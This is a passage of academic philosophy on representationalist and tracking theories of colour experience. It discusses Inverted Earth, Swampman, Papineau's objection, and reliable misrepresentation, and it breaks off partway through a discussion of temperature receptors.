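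On her first day R still represents red, so her experience misrepresents the tomato's colour. Block thought that over the next fifty years R would come to represent green, because green things now normally cause it and she has joined a community that uses "red" to mean green. But she would still say that tomatoes look the way they always did, and Block thought we should believe her. If he is right, the content of her experience has changed but its phenomenal character hasn't, so the two can't be the same thing.

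*Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism* (Macpherson 2005) shows that the story also threatens the weaker claim that experiences with the same content must have the same character. If Block is right about content, the woman's experience of grass on Earth and her experience of a tomato on Inverted Earth fifty years later both represent green, yet she would say that they are as different as red and green ever were.

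Macpherson reports that Block thought we could actually carry out the essentials of the story, using two large isolated buildings and virtual reality goggles.

### What each theory predicts

Block's argument assumes that the content of the traveller's experience changes. Whether it does depends on which conditions fix content. *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* (Bain 2007) compares the options by taking a formula like Tye's definition and varying only the conditions.

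Suppose first that optimal conditions are those typical for the person at the time. When the woman leaves Earth, these don't include wearing lenses, and R covaries with red. After fifty years they do, so R covaries with green and has come to represent it. If content determines phenomenal character, a green tomato now looks to her the way limes looked on Earth. Her experiences are accurate again, but the colours she experiences have all been reversed, although nothing in her brain needs to have changed.

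Now suppose that the optimal conditions are those for which human vision evolved. Our ancestors lived on Earth without inverting lenses, and the woman's journey can't change that. R goes on representing red, tomatoes go on looking red to her, and her experience misrepresents their colour for the rest of her life. Dretske accepts this conclusion, which fits her report that she notices no difference. He allows her beliefs about colour to change, since they depend on learning.

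Bain groups Millikan with Dretske here, but the implications of her theory might be less clear. She also allows learning to produce functions, and for fifty years the traveller has successfully used R to pick out green things. Some of R's learned functions would then require something green to be there. This would affect how tomatoes look only if learned functions can contribute to phenomenal content, which Dretske denies.

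### The hard line

Someone who thinks that content depends on present covariation could accept that the traveller's experiences turn into their opposites. The difficulty is explaining why she doesn't notice. Tye (1998, *Inverted earth, swampman, and representationalism*) and Lycan both answered that her memories change too. When she says after fifty years that the tomatoes of her childhood looked red, she means that they looked green. Her claim is false, but it matches how tomatoes look to her now.

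One objection is that she could picture a tomato from Earth and compare it with the one in front of her. According to Macpherson, Tye replied that we construct memory images rather than retrieving them like old photographs. We build them from symbols for colours and other features, arranged in something like a grid. If a colour symbol changes its meaning, so does every memory image that contains it. The traveller would therefore be comparing an experience of green with a memory that had come to represent green.

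Block replied that using this view of memory to defend the same view of experience "seems a bit pathetic". Bain thinks this is unfair, because Block had challenged representationalists to explain how the traveller could be so wrong about her experiences, and they are entitled to give the explanation that would hold if their view were true. Bain adds that Block himself thinks she is wrong about the *content* of her past experiences, so Block needs a reason to trust her about their character.

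Bain seems right that the appeal to memory is a legitimate defence. But as Bartlett points out, it shows only that the traveller wouldn't notice if her experiences changed. It gives no reason to think they would change. Bartlett argues that the covariation theorist needs to give such a reason, because Harman designed the story to make this kind of theory plausible. He compares the story with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Many people find it natural to say that "water" means something different there, but very few find it natural to say that tomatoes would come to look different to the traveller.

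Lycan also suggested that the change might be too slow to notice. Bartlett responds by imagining Kay, an abductee who can detect even the slowest change because surgeons have improved her visual system. If Kay remarks that tomatoes look different, something in her body must have changed to make her say so. That bodily change could explain her new experience, and the theory that experience depends on surroundings would lose its support. So the covariation theorist needs the change to be impossible to notice, however good one's eyesight.

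For the same reason, ordinary forgetting doesn't help. *The memory-color effect* discusses the suggestion that someone with inverted colours might stop finding them strange, forget how things used to look and so report no difference. This could well happen, but forgetting involves a change in the brain, and on the hard line the traveller's experience has to change without one.

Bartlett may be asking for too much when he demands support from outside the theory. If we had strong enough reasons to accept a covariation theory, we could also accept its strange implication about the traveller. But the usual reasons for tracking representationalism, such as after-images and the argument from transparency, support Dretske's version just as well. His version doesn't imply that she is wrong about how tomatoes used to look, so those reasons can't outweigh her testimony.

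### Halfway between red and green

Tye defended the hard line for nearly twelve pages of his 2000 book before giving it up for a different reason. Nobody thinks one day among green tomatoes would be enough for R to come to represent green, but fifty years is supposed to be, so there must be a period in between when R represents neither colour clearly. Tye could find no plausible account of what a tomato would look like to the traveller during this period.

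The tomato can't come to look orange to the traveller, then yellow, then green. Speaks points out that such a change through the spectrum would refute representationalism. R doesn't covary with yellow things at any stage of the story, so if the tomato looked yellow to her, her experience would have the character of seeing yellow without the content.

Tye rejected the idea that R might represent *red or green* for a while, because the two colours are opposites and it is hard to imagine a tomato looking both reddish and greenish all over. The idea would also fit badly with his claim that disjunctions cause nothing.

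Bill Brewer, whom Bain discusses, proposed that the colours gradually fade from her experiences, leaving only black, white and shades of grey. We can at least imagine this, but her brain and behaviour are supposed to be just as they would have been if she had stayed at home. She would therefore separate tomatoes from limes without hesitation and insist that their colours were strikingly different, even though both looked grey to her. It's also unclear why R would represent grey, since R doesn't covary with grey things either.

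A sudden switch would avoid the intermediate period. Against this, Macpherson imagines Morag, a courier who travels between the planets and wears inverting lenses only on Inverted Earth. She puts them in or takes them out on a shuttle with a grey interior, which looks the same with or without them. If R represents red on one planet and green on the other, her memories have to switch on every trip or she would notice the difference. If the trip were very short and she spent it picturing a tomato she had just seen, her mental image would have to turn from red to green while she was attending to it, without her noticing. Tye himself denied that anyone could miss such a change within a single setting.

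The covariation theorist could reply that Morag's surroundings include both planets. But then R does not covary with any single colour, and Macpherson asks what it would be like for her to be in R at all.

Lycan isn't troubled by the transition, but it differs from ordinary vagueness. Though there is no first day on which a man is bald, he has a definite number of hairs on every day. The representationalist can't point to anything similarly definite about what it is like for the traveller to see a tomato, because on this view what it is like consists in the content that has become vague.

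### Taking the lenses out

Tye later argued that the content of the traveller's experiences never changes, because conditions are not optimal for someone wearing inverting lenses. If she took the lenses out, R would again covary with red, so R represents red however long she stays among green tomatoes.

Tye still has to explain why wearing the lenses isn't optimal for her. After fifty years they are perfectly normal for her, and she would be badly confused without them. His design clause provides a reason, because human eyes didn't evolve behind inverting lenses. Dretske's verdict rests on the same fact about our ancestors. Once Tye has appealed to it, he needs covariation only to tell him what R tracks without the lenses. (The clause wouldn't help him with a creature that had no evolutionary history and made the same journey.)

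This verdict creates a problem about the traveller's knowledge of her own mind. Tye and Dretske both accept that her beliefs adjust to her new surroundings. After forty years, when she says that tomatoes look red to her, she means that they look green, but they still look red to her. Macpherson concludes that the traveller would be radically mistaken about what her present experiences are like, and argues that representationalists of this kind could avoid this only by rejecting Putnam's view of how surroundings affect the content of thoughts.

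Speaks doubts that the change would be so radical. Philosophers like Putnam claimed only that a person's surroundings *sometimes* make a difference to what she thinks, so they could accept that our beliefs about colour get their content from our colour experiences. On that view, the traveller still means red by "red". She correctly believes that tomatoes look red to her, but wrongly believes that they are red. This seems a better description of her situation, even though it implies that she and her neighbours have misunderstood each other for forty years. Tye and Dretske face the same problem, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

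### Born with the colours reversed

The traveller could take her lenses out, but someone might be born with inverted colour vision. Suppose two of the pigments in a girl's cones are swapped. Red things then put her into G, the state that grass causes in other people, and green things put her into R. She learns the word "red" when her parents point at tomatoes, and she can pick ripe fruit as well as anyone.

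If content depends on present covariation, there is nothing wrong with her colour vision. G covaries with red in her, so it represents red, and tomatoes look red to her. Tye instead says that such people misperceive colours, because their states no longer track what they were designed to track. On this view G represents green, so tomatoes look green to her, and she will probably never find out that she is wrong.

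In *Tye-dyed Teleology and the Inverted Spectrum* (2011), Jason Ford objects that natural selection can't support this verdict. Selection can favour one arrangement over another only if the difference between them affects survival or reproduction. But people with the girl's arrangement would behave just like people with the usual one, so selection can't have favoured the usual one over hers. Tye then seems to have no grounds for saying that R was designed to track red rather than green, or that the girl is wrong and the rest of us are right.

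Tye could question whether the two arrangements would produce the same behaviour. Macpherson reports that Tye has noted that there is a blackish blue but no blackish yellow, so someone with those two colours inverted would describe dark shades differently. But this difference would help Tye against Ford only if it had affected how many offspring our ancestors had, which seems unlikely.

His better answer is that R's function depends on its ancestry, not on any advantage over the reversed arrangement. Some people's internal organs are a mirror image of everyone else's, and their hearts usually pump well. Ordinary hearts can have the function of pumping because selection favoured them over hearts that pumped badly, even if it never favoured them over mirror-image ones.

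Similarly, R may have helped our ancestors to find red fruit and so to outcompete animals that couldn't tell red from green, which would help to explain why we have R. If their colour vision had been reversed from the start, G would have done the same job and would now have the function of indicating red, but it wasn't reversed. Godfrey-Smith's account, which ties functions to recent selection, supports the same answer. New mutations for colour blindness keep arising, so selection could maintain the usual arrangement against them even if the girl's arrangement was never among the alternatives.

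So Ford is right that selection can't favour one of two equally useful arrangements, but it doesn't follow that R has no function of indicating red. Tye's verdict about the girl, however, also requires her G to belong to the same lineage as ours. If we classified brain states by what they do, her G would belong with our R, since both respond to tomatoes and help people to pick them. But biologists often classify parts of animals by descent, which is why a bat's wing counts as a forelimb. By that standard, her G is the same kind of state as ours, because the same genes build the brain cells involved and only the pigments in her eyes are out of place. G then has the function of indicating green, and she misperceives tomatoes, although this does her no harm.

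The answer depends on the two arrangements having different histories. If both had existed since colour vision began, and people with one had always had children with people with the other, G would have helped some of the girl's ancestors by tracking red and others by tracking green. No single function would then determine what her G represents, and Ford's objection would succeed.

Inversion is also not an error if a whole species evolved with it. Bain imagines people like us whose corneas have an extra layer that works just like an inverting lens. A red cube puts one of them, Len, into brain state G. G was useful to Len's ancestors because it tracked red, so for him it represents red. A red tomato would therefore look red to Len and green to the girl, although it puts them both into G.

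Suppose the girl's condition is hereditary and her descendants eventually form a separate population. Her children misperceive colours as she does, but after thousands of generations her descendants are in the same position as Len. If functions depend on recent selection, G gradually loses its old function and acquires the new one. At some point tomatoes stop looking green to these people and start looking red, without any relevant change in their eyes or brains. Tye gave up the hard line because of this same transition, but here it takes many lifetimes, so nobody has to misremember how tomatoes used to look. But a tomato must still look some way to the people born halfway through, and it's no easier to say how it looks to them than to the traveller.

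## Swampman: a physical duplicate with no history

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson described a creature with no ancestors, unlike the travellers and populations in the earlier stories. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

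In the passage Millikan quotes at the start of *On Swampkinds* (1996), Davidson writes that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because Swampman has never met them or anyone else. Davidson also couldn't see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes, or have any thoughts. He was writing about meaning and thought, but critics have since used the case against function-based theories. The case is more awkward for these theories when they are also theories of experience.

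### Why Swampman would feel nothing

Suppose Swampman looks at a ripe tomato in daylight. His eyes and brain are like those of anyone with ordinary colour vision, so he enters R. On Dretske's theory, we can then reason as follows:

1. R represents red in Swampman only if it has the function of indicating red.
2. It has this function only if selection favoured earlier states of its kind for indicating red.
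3. Swampman has no ancestors, and his brain resembles Davidson's only by chance, so his R has no earlier states of its kind.
4. So R represents nothing in him.
5. What an experience is like consists in what it represents.
6. So there is nothing it is like for Swampman to look at the tomato.

The same reasoning applies to his other senses. If he touches a hot stove, he will shout and pull his hand away, but he won't feel pain. Millikan's theory also implies that R represents nothing in him, because nothing in his brain has the function of using R. But she isn't committed to step 5.

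According to Macpherson, most philosophers would take this result to refute the theory. She also reports Sydney Shoemaker's worry that if such creatures are possible, none of us can know that we aren't one of them. Dretske replies that Swampman at first has no thoughts either, so anyone who can wonder whether she is such a creature isn't one.

But this answer works only until Swampman starts to learn, because Dretske holds that beliefs get their content from learning. After a few months Swampman could presumably have beliefs about tomatoes, and perhaps even the belief that they look red to him, although nothing looks any way to him. He would hold this belief as confidently as we do. Macpherson herself isn't persuaded by Shoemaker's worry, because we may know our own experiences by being directly acquainted with them.

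### A car built by a whirlwind

Dretske accepted that Swampman has no experiences, and in 1996 he offered an example to make this easier to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a conference paper, describes the example, in which a whirlwind happens to assemble a car that is identical, molecule for molecule, to Dretske's Toyota Tercel. Nobody put the fuel gauge in this "Twin-Tercel" to show how much petrol is in the tank, so it doesn't have the function of indicating that. Dretske concluded that the gauge doesn't represent the petrol level, and he expected his readers to agree and to draw the same conclusion about Swampman.

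The example does support Dretske's distinction between indicating and representing. Suppose the needle points to half when the tank is a quarter full. This would be an error in Dretske's own car, but it is hard to see what would make it an error in Twin-Tercel. A driver who worked out how the needle moves could still use it to decide when to fill up.

The comparison between the two cars gives much less support to Dretske's conclusion about experience. Nobody thinks a fuel gauge has experiences, whether a factory or a whirlwind made it, so the comparison can't show that a creature without functions would have none. Someone could agree with Dretske about the gauge, accept that R represents nothing in Swampman, and still reject step 5.

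*Teleosemantics and Swampman* gives a better example, though it concerns belief. Swampwoman is a creature formed by chance whose brain only loosely resembles Millikan's, and who copes badly with her surroundings. We aren't inclined to say that she has many false beliefs about her house and her cats. We would be much more inclined to say this about Millikan if an accident scrambled her brain into the same state, and the difference seems to lie in their histories.

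However, most people would probably judge Swampwoman's experiences differently. If her visual system were so jumbled that grey pebbles put her into R, it would be natural to say that pebbles look red to her, whatever her history. The conference paper doesn't deny this. It allows that Swampman has experiences and argues only that his mental states can't be true or false.

### Imaginary creatures and real kinds

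Millikan also replies more generally that a theory of representation describes what she calls a *real kind*. The members of a real kind are alike for a reason, so we can learn about some of them by studying others. Human beings have similar eyes because they inherited them from common ancestors. Swampman's eyes are like ours only because Davidson stipulated that they were. He therefore doesn't belong to the kind the theory describes, and can't be a counterexample to it.

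Papineau made a similar reply, which Peters (2014) discusses in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*. An imaginary planet like Twin Earth doesn't show that water isn't H₂O, and Papineau thought that imaginary Swampmen were just as irrelevant to his theory of content. He conceded that real Swampmen would threaten it. We might dismiss a few as odd exceptions for the sake of a simpler theory, but not if they were common.

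The comparison with water works less well for experience, because a liquid can look and taste just like water without being water, but a state that feels just like pain is pain. Dretske's theory is about what experience is, not just what usually goes with it. So the critic only has to show that Swampman could feel something, not that he belongs to the same kind as us.

Swampman may also be useful even if he isn't an example of anything. Ewert's strips of card weren't worms, but they helped to show which features of worms toads respond to. Philosophers of science can use Swampman in a similar way. Suppose Davidson goes to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither team knows which man it has. Each team describes what its subject's brain states represent in order to explain how he finds his way around, remembers things and tells colours apart. There is no obvious reason why the team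 with Swampman would do any worse. If it did just as well by the same methods, these explanations don't depend on a history of selection, and a definition of representation meant to fit them shouldn't require one either.

This is a good argument against anyone who defends historical functions on the grounds that science needs them. Colour-blindness might be an exception. If Davidson and Swampman were both colour-blind, each team would say that its subject's eyes were not working properly. On a historical theory of function, this would be true of Davidson but false of Swampman. But the teams would probably judge each man by comparing him with other people, so even here they might not be relying on history.

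The argument settles much less about experience, because researchers could explain in detail how Swampman separates red fruit from green without learning whether any of the fruit looks red to him.

### The first animal with a new sense

Peters answers the reply about imaginary creatures more directly, with a case that must really have occurred. Suppose a mutation gives an animal an inner state that no animal has had before. The state occurs when a certain danger is near, and it makes her run away, so she lives longer and has many offspring, who inherit it. On a historical theory, the state has a function and represents the danger in her offspring, where it has a short history of selection, but not in her, although she runs from the same things in the same way.

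If representation evolved, every basic kind of representation must have begun with some such animal. So there have been many of them, and Papineau can't dismiss them as imaginary or as rare exceptions. Peters adds that gradual evolution doesn't affect his argument, which requires only some difference, however small, between the last state that represented nothing and the first that represented something.

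Dretske can reduce the number of these cases, because a new state that belongs to an existing colour sense may have a systemic function. But this reasoning can't apply to the first animal that had a colour sense.

If experience consists in having such content, the first animal with the new state felt nothing, while her offspring felt something but behaved exactly the same way. Peters argues that experience would then make no difference to what animals do. Yet surely the pain makes you pull your hand off a hot plate. And if experience has no effects, it is hard to explain why it evolved.

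Peters also mentions a puzzle from Graham Macdonald. If the mother's state represents nothing, representing can't have helped her survive, so how could selection ever favour representing? Dretske can solve this puzzle. The state helped her because it *indicated* danger, which it did as well in her as in her offspring. The state came to represent danger once selection had favoured it for indicating danger.

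But this solution makes the problem about experience worse. It implies that indicating danger helped all these animals, while feeling began only a generation later and added nothing to that benefit. This is a problem because we think pain makes us move our hands. The first heart raises no similar problem. It pumped blood before it had the function of pumping, but nobody thinks that having the function is what moves the blood.

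Tye's account has the same problem. On any tracking theory, what a pain represents depends partly on things outside the body, but the nerves that move the hand respond only to what happens inside the body. The first animal with a new sense shows the problem clearly, but historical functions are only one source of it.

### Experience without content

Papineau's own reason for rejecting representationalism also concerns causes. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau (2023) argues that conscious experiences are concrete events with causes and effects, whereas representing something is a relation to something abstract, such as a property that perhaps nothing nearby has. He thinks that relations to abstract things can't cause anything, so he concludes that having an experience can't be the same as representing something. Pautz replied that a mental property can have effects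 as long as it depends on physical facts in the right way. Papineau accepts this in general but denies that it applies to relations to abstract things.

He therefore separates two facts about a person who sees something yellow. She is in an inner state that has its phenomenal character by itself. The state also represents something yellow, but only because of its connection with her surroundings. If a brain in a vat in space were in the same inner states, it would have the same experiences. It would even have states that felt like beliefs, but none of these states would represent anything.

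On this view, a tomato looks to Swampman just as it looks to anyone else, although R represents nothing in him. Papineau rejects step 5, so he can accept steps 1 to 4 and keep a historical theory of content.

This is probably the easiest way to deal with Swampman, but it gives up the idea that made theories of content relevant to what experience is like. It also faces an objection from Pautz, who argues that we can't say what it is to have a visual experience of an orange moving to the right without mentioning roundness and movement to the right. Papineau admits that his view conflicts with common sense, but he doesn't think common sense is a reliable guide. He points out that when a box looks further away than an orange, we aren't tempted to say that one part of our experience is further away than another. He recognises that Pautz could agree, since Pautz says only that the experience *represents*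 these spatial features.

### Tye's clause for creatures without a history

Tye wanted to keep representationalism and allow Swampman to have experiences. In his 1998 article, which Peters quotes, he said that normal conditions depend on the kind of creature. For a creature that was designed, as we were by selection, they are the conditions it was designed to operate in. For any other creature, they are the conditions in which it "happens to be located or settled, if it is functioning well" there for long enough. We can call this the *success clause*.

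Tye added the clause because Swampman can do well or badly. If light bent in strange ways, so that he badly misjudged the sizes and shapes of things, he wouldn't survive for long. In daylight on Earth, he walks around the furniture and picks ripe tomatoes. R covaries with red in these conditions, so it represents red, and tomatoes look red to him. If he then walks into the room with the red lamp, the white wall also looks red to him, and he is wrong about it, as an ordinary person would be.

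It is less clear what Tye should say about Swampman's first day. If Swampman has to function well for a week before his surroundings count as normal, he has no experiences for a week and then suddenly has them, without any relevant change in his brain. Tye would do better to count conditions as normal if Swampman *would* go on functioning well in them. This isn't a large change, because Tye's definition of representation already concerns what would happen.

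The success clause also brings back the problem of the depot with sodium lamps. If Swampman worked there successfully for years, Y (the state that lemons cause in daylight) would come to represent *pale* in him but still represent *yellow* in an ordinary colleague.

Peters makes a different objection. Suppose the first animal with a new inner state runs away whenever she sees a certain slithery creature, which is harmless. Running away wastes her energy, so Peters infers that on Tye's view the state doesn't represent these creatures and she isn't conscious of them. If the creatures then caught a disease that would kill her, running away would help her, so she would become conscious of them. If they were cured, she would stop being conscious of them, although her brain and behaviour would have stayed the same throughout.

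This seems too hasty as an objection to what Tye wrote. He requires the *creature* to be functioning well, not each of its states to be useful. An animal that sometimes runs away from nothing can still be doing well overall, and the state would then represent what it covaries with. The objection works if the harmless creatures are so common that she spends most of her time running and slowly starves. In that case, infecting them could determine whether her surroundings count as normal. That is still a strange result, even if it would occur less often than Peters suggests.

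### Swampman goes to Inverted Earth

In a 1998 variant that Speaks describes, Block sends Swampman to Inverted Earth. Like the other traveller, Swampman gets inverting lenses on the way. After some years he is settled and functioning well there. According to the success clause, wearing the lenses is now normal for him. Green things cause R in him, so R comes to represent green, and a tomato that used to look red to him comes to look green.

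This is the gradual change that Tye couldn't make sense of for the ordinary traveller. The design clause rules it out for her, but it doesn't apply to Swampman because nothing designed him. If the two travelled together and looked at the same tomato fifty years later, it would look red to her and green to him.

According to Speaks, Tye tried in his 2000 book to describe optimal conditions so that seeing on Earth without lenses is optimal for Swampman as well as for us. Both travellers would then experience the tomato as red and be wrong about it. But it is hard to justify this verdict by appeal to how well Swampman's responses suit his surroundings, because on Inverted Earth he copes much better with the lenses than he would without them.

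Tye could point out that Swampman was already functioning well on Earth before he had the lenses. That reply would make the content of his experiences depend on his past, although on his own past rather than that of any ancestors.

Speaks then considers a duplicate that first appears on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in its eyes. It has never seen anything without them, so an appeal to its past can't help. Tye might say that the lenses are only an obstruction to its vision. For an evolved creature, we can distinguish an obstruction from a part of the eye by asking what selection favoured. By that test, an inherited layer on the cornea can be part of somebody's eye even if it inverts colours. But this duplicate's lenses and corneas appeared in the same instant, and neither has a purpose. To say that only the corneas belong to its eyes is to treat it as if it had inherited human eyes.

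Tye would therefore do better to say that R represents green in this duplicate from the beginning. This answer is consistent and avoids the problem of gradual change, since tomatoes have never looked red to the duplicate. But suppose someone later brings it to Earth and removes its lenses. Red things now cause R, and after a few years the duplicate has settled down and is doing well. The success clause then implies that R changes from representing green to representing red, and Tye again has to say how things look during the change.

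### Two clauses or one idea

Bartlett describes the theory in Tye's 2000 book as a mixture of covariation and evolutionary history. Tye may have added the success clause only to get the right answer about Swampman.

Tye can reply that both clauses express the same idea, that a state's content depends on the conditions its owner is suited to. Creatures usually suit their surroundings because of selection, but they could also do so by luck, just as a key can fit a lock by chance rather than because a locksmith cut it to fit. The two clauses also rarely conflict. If Swampman had children and his descendants stayed on Earth, selection would eventually give their colour vision functions. The design clause would then apply to them instead of the success clause, but tomatoes would look red to them the whole time.

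But if being suited to one's surroundings is what matters, it should matter for evolved creatures too. The night guard is well suited to her depot, and after fifty years the ordinary traveller is well suited to Inverted Earth. Tye would then have to say that the colours they experience have changed, and he introduced the design clause to avoid saying that. If design is what matters instead, Swampman has no experiences. To avoid both results, Tye has to say that design overrides success whenever a creature has both, and being suited to one's surroundings doesn't explain why it should. So the charge seems largely justified.

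The two-clause theory is also in some tension with Tye's claim that disjunctions cause nothing. On this theory, to represent red is to covary with red either in the conditions one was designed for or in conditions where one happens to do well. If this is a mere disjunction, representing red has no effects. Tye would need to show that it is a single general property, as he must for redness.

Peters notes that Tye eventually came to agree with Dretske about Swampman. This makes the theory simpler, but Tye must then accept that Swampman feels nothing when he burns his hand.

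### A brain alone in space

Swampman has eyes, and coloured things affect them. Suppose instead that chance produces only a brain in a vat, in a distant galaxy with nothing blue near it. For a moment it is in exactly the same internal state as the brain of a woman on Earth who is looking at a blueberry.

The success clause gives the brain's states no content, because the brain isn't functioning well or badly in any surroundings. It doesn't help to ask what these states would covary with if the brain had a body, because one could connect it to a body in many ways. In some of them, the state that blue causes in the woman would respond to yellow things or to loud noises.

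We can't consistently say that the brain has an experience of blue, that having this experience consists in representing blue, and that representing blue requires some physical connection with blue. Papineau denies that the experience consists in representing anything. Pautz holds that such a brain would have the same experiences we do, and that these represent features such as roundness. He concludes that this kind of representing isn't a physical relation, a view that Papineau calls "a kind of magic". A tracking theorist has to deny that the brain experiences blue.

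Defenders of this denial ask why anyone is so confident that the brain would see blue. Pure reasoning doesn't seem to show that it would, since no description of a brain's physical state logically implies anything about what its owner experiences. Common sense doesn't clearly support the claim either, because we ordinarily think of seeing as a relation to the things around us. If the confidence comes from science, people who share it should say which findings support the claim so that we can assess them.

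Surgeons can make a patient see flashes of colour by stimulating her visual cortex, even when nothing of that colour is in the room. A tracking theorist can say that the stimulation produces states that already had their content, because her brain has spent years connected to her eyes, and her ancestors' brains were connected to theirs. Every brain studied so far has had such a history, so we can't learn from these experiments what a brain without one would experience. Pautz's evidence about the intensity of pain is more of a threat to tracking theories, but it doesn't show that a brain could experience blue without ever having had any connection with blue.

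It is therefore easier to defend the claim that the isolated brain doesn't experience blue than the claim that Swampman doesn't. The brain has no connection with blue, while Swampman is in a certain state when, and because, something blue is in front of him. Tye's success clause allows us to treat the two cases differently, but Dretske's theory doesn't, because neither the brain nor Swampman has a history.

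## Senses that err in the same way every time: colour and temperature

Both theories can explain an occasional error, such as when the white wall under the red lamp puts the woman into R. Mendelovici asks whether they could also allow for a sense that is never right. She calls this *reliable misrepresentation*, where a sense gets a feature of the world wrong in the same way every time the circumstances are the same.

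She borrows the idea from statistics. A reliable test gives the same person much the same score each time, while a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. Some critics of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, think it is reliable but not valid. They think people's scores stay steady because they depend on something stable, such as parental income, rather than on how well people will do at college. Similarly, one property could regularly cause a brain state that represents a different property, which nothing has.

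This differs from hallucination, which doesn't occur regularly in response to anything outside the perceiver. It also differs from ordinary illusions, which do occur regularly but involve states that are right on other occasions.

### A red car in a world without colours

Suppose that R represents a simple property, redness, and that nothing has ever had it. Surfaces reflect light in different proportions, but none of them is red. Mendelovici's argument doesn't require this to be true, only that a theory of content shouldn't rule it out. She argues that tracking theories do:

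1. On any tracking theory, R represents what it tracks in certain content-fixing conditions.
2. So R can't be wrong in those conditions, or in others of the same kind.
3. A state that is always wrong can still be useful if it occurs regularly.
4. If R is useful, it will normally occur in content-fixing conditions, because these are the conditions in which it helps its owner or helped her ancestors.
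5. So R can't be both useful and always wrong, at least while conditions stay the same.

Her example for step 3 is the woman finding her car. The car reflects mostly long-wavelength light, so it puts the woman into R, and the grey cars around it don't. She looks for something red and finds her car every time. She can do this even though the car isn't red, as long as it looks the same as it did yesterday and different from the cars next to it.

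If the conditions that fix a state's content are those in which the state helps its owner flourish, they include the conditions in this car park. R tracks a way of reflecting light there, so R represents that way of reflecting light, and her experience is accurate after all. To maintain that R is always wrong, the theorist would have to say that R never helps her, which is plainly false.

Appealing to past selection gives almost the same result. R led the woman's ancestors to ripe fruit, although the fruit wasn't red either. On this view, selection favoured R for tracking a way of reflecting light, so that is what R represents. A function theorist could allow R to be always wrong today only if the world was once coloured and later lost its colours. Even then, R would remain useful because it tracked reflected light, and the error would end once enough generations of selection had made R represent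 that instead. Tye's design clause gives the same result, because the conditions in which human vision evolved would have contained no red things.

Mendelovici uses the term *clean* for the cases that tracking theories rule out. In a clean case, a state is always wrong, even though it is useful, stays useful over generations, and has a strong causal connection to something.

Tye would reject the supposition, since he identifies colours with ways of reflecting light. Mendelovici objects that a tracking theory makes this sort of conclusion too easy to reach. We know that we have experiences of red and that they are useful. If we also knew that a tracking theory was true, we could infer that red things exist, or once did, without examining any surfaces. She thinks a theory of the mind shouldn't settle whether objects are red.

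Mendelovici also thinks that psychologists might need reliable misrepresentation to explain behaviour. We can find a particular dictionary in a dark room by lifting things, but someone might also infer from how heavy the dictionary feels that it would be hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps the feeling represents heaviness as something the book has in itself, although it tracks a relation between the book and the Earth. The tracking would explain why we find the right book, and the false content would explain the bad inference. She admits that other explanations are possible; Dretske, for instance, could say that the feeling is accurate and the person has mistaken beliefs about gravity.

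### Cockroaches and laboratory toads

In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga (2013) defended function theories, particularly Millikan's, and pointed out that they allow a state to be wrong most of the time. When air moves fast enough past the sensitive hairs at the rear of a cockroach's body, certain neurons fire and the cockroach runs. Running helped earlier cockroaches only when a predator was near, so on Millikan's theory the firing represents a predator. Most gusts of air don't come from predators, so the firing is probably false more often than not. Selection can still favour this response, because a needless run wastes a little energy while a missed predator may be fatal.

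On Tye's definition, the neurons represent fast-moving air, since they fire when, only when and because air moves fast, and do so in the conditions for which the hairs evolved. That makes them right every time. Millikan's theory therefore allows frequent error in a healthy animal in its natural surroundings, where Tye's implies there is none. This counts in her favour only if the cockroach really is making a mistake, which is as hard to establish as it was for the toad and the strip of black card.

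Artiga also describes a toad raised in a laboratory where the only moving black things are nutritious pellets. If its prey-catching state represents flies, the toad is wrong all its life. (If the state represents food, as Millikan's theory seems to imply, the toad is right about the pellets.) If flies died out, every toad would be wrong, possibly for centuries, because selection takes time to change a state's function.

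In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016), Mendelovici accepted part of this. Her original definition required a state to be wrong in most or all cases. She now required it to be wrong in all cases, which excludes the cockroach. Toads without flies may satisfy the definition, but they aren't a clean case, because the error wouldn't last.

Artiga agrees that function theories rule out clean cases, but he doesn't see why this is a problem. If R represents whatever explains its selection, then R can't represent one property when a different one explains its selection. He thinks Mendelovici has only restated the theory.

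She replies that a consequence can be obvious and still be unacceptable. Suppose someone held that imagining something is the same as its being true, so that whatever is imagined is true. This theorist couldn't defend that consequence by saying that, on the theory, it means only that whatever is true is true. We already know that people imagine false things, and the theory has to fit that.

This is a fair reply, but it requires us to know something about what R represents before we accept any theory. Mendelovici thinks we know this from introspection and from the inferences people draw. She points out that tracking theorists rely on such knowledge when they reject disjunctive contents. If they reject *red, or white under red light* on the grounds that R obviously doesn't represent it, they can't consistently say that we need a theory to know what R represents.

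Still, introspection seems to tell us that R represents red, but supposing a world without colours also requires knowing that red isn't a way of reflecting light. Mendelovici has shown that tracking theories exclude a possibility that we would expect to be open. This is a real problem for both covariation and teleological theories, but it doesn't refute them.

If scientists found that colour experiences tracked nothing at all, Artiga would fall back on saying that they represented nothing, and so misrepresented nothing. Mendelovici objects that we would then have no concept of colour, and couldn't even think that nothing is coloured. Dretske and Tye would have a bigger problem. Artiga's theory concerns only content, but they are representationalists, so they would have to conclude that there is nothing it is like to see a tomato. In practice, they would hardly ever need this answer, because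 a state that helps us find cars must be tracking something.

### Warm and cold receptors

A world without colours is hypothetical, but our actual sense of temperature seems to err regularly. In *Of sensory systems and the "aboutness" of mental states*, Akins (1996) argued that philosophers who try to explain mental content wrongly assume that a sensory signal occurs when and only when a certain feature of the world is present. Dretske's parasite, which senses that its host is at 18°C, fits this assumption, but Akins argued that human skin does not.

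Van Westen (2023), in *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception*, explains that cold and warmth activate different nerve fibres, neither of which works like a thermometer. Cold receptors fire most when the skin stays between 20 and 30°C, and fire little or not at all below 17 or above 40. Warm receptors become active at about 30°C, fire most at around 40 to 43, and have almost stopped by 50. The same firing rate can therefore occur at two different temperatures, one on each side of the peak.

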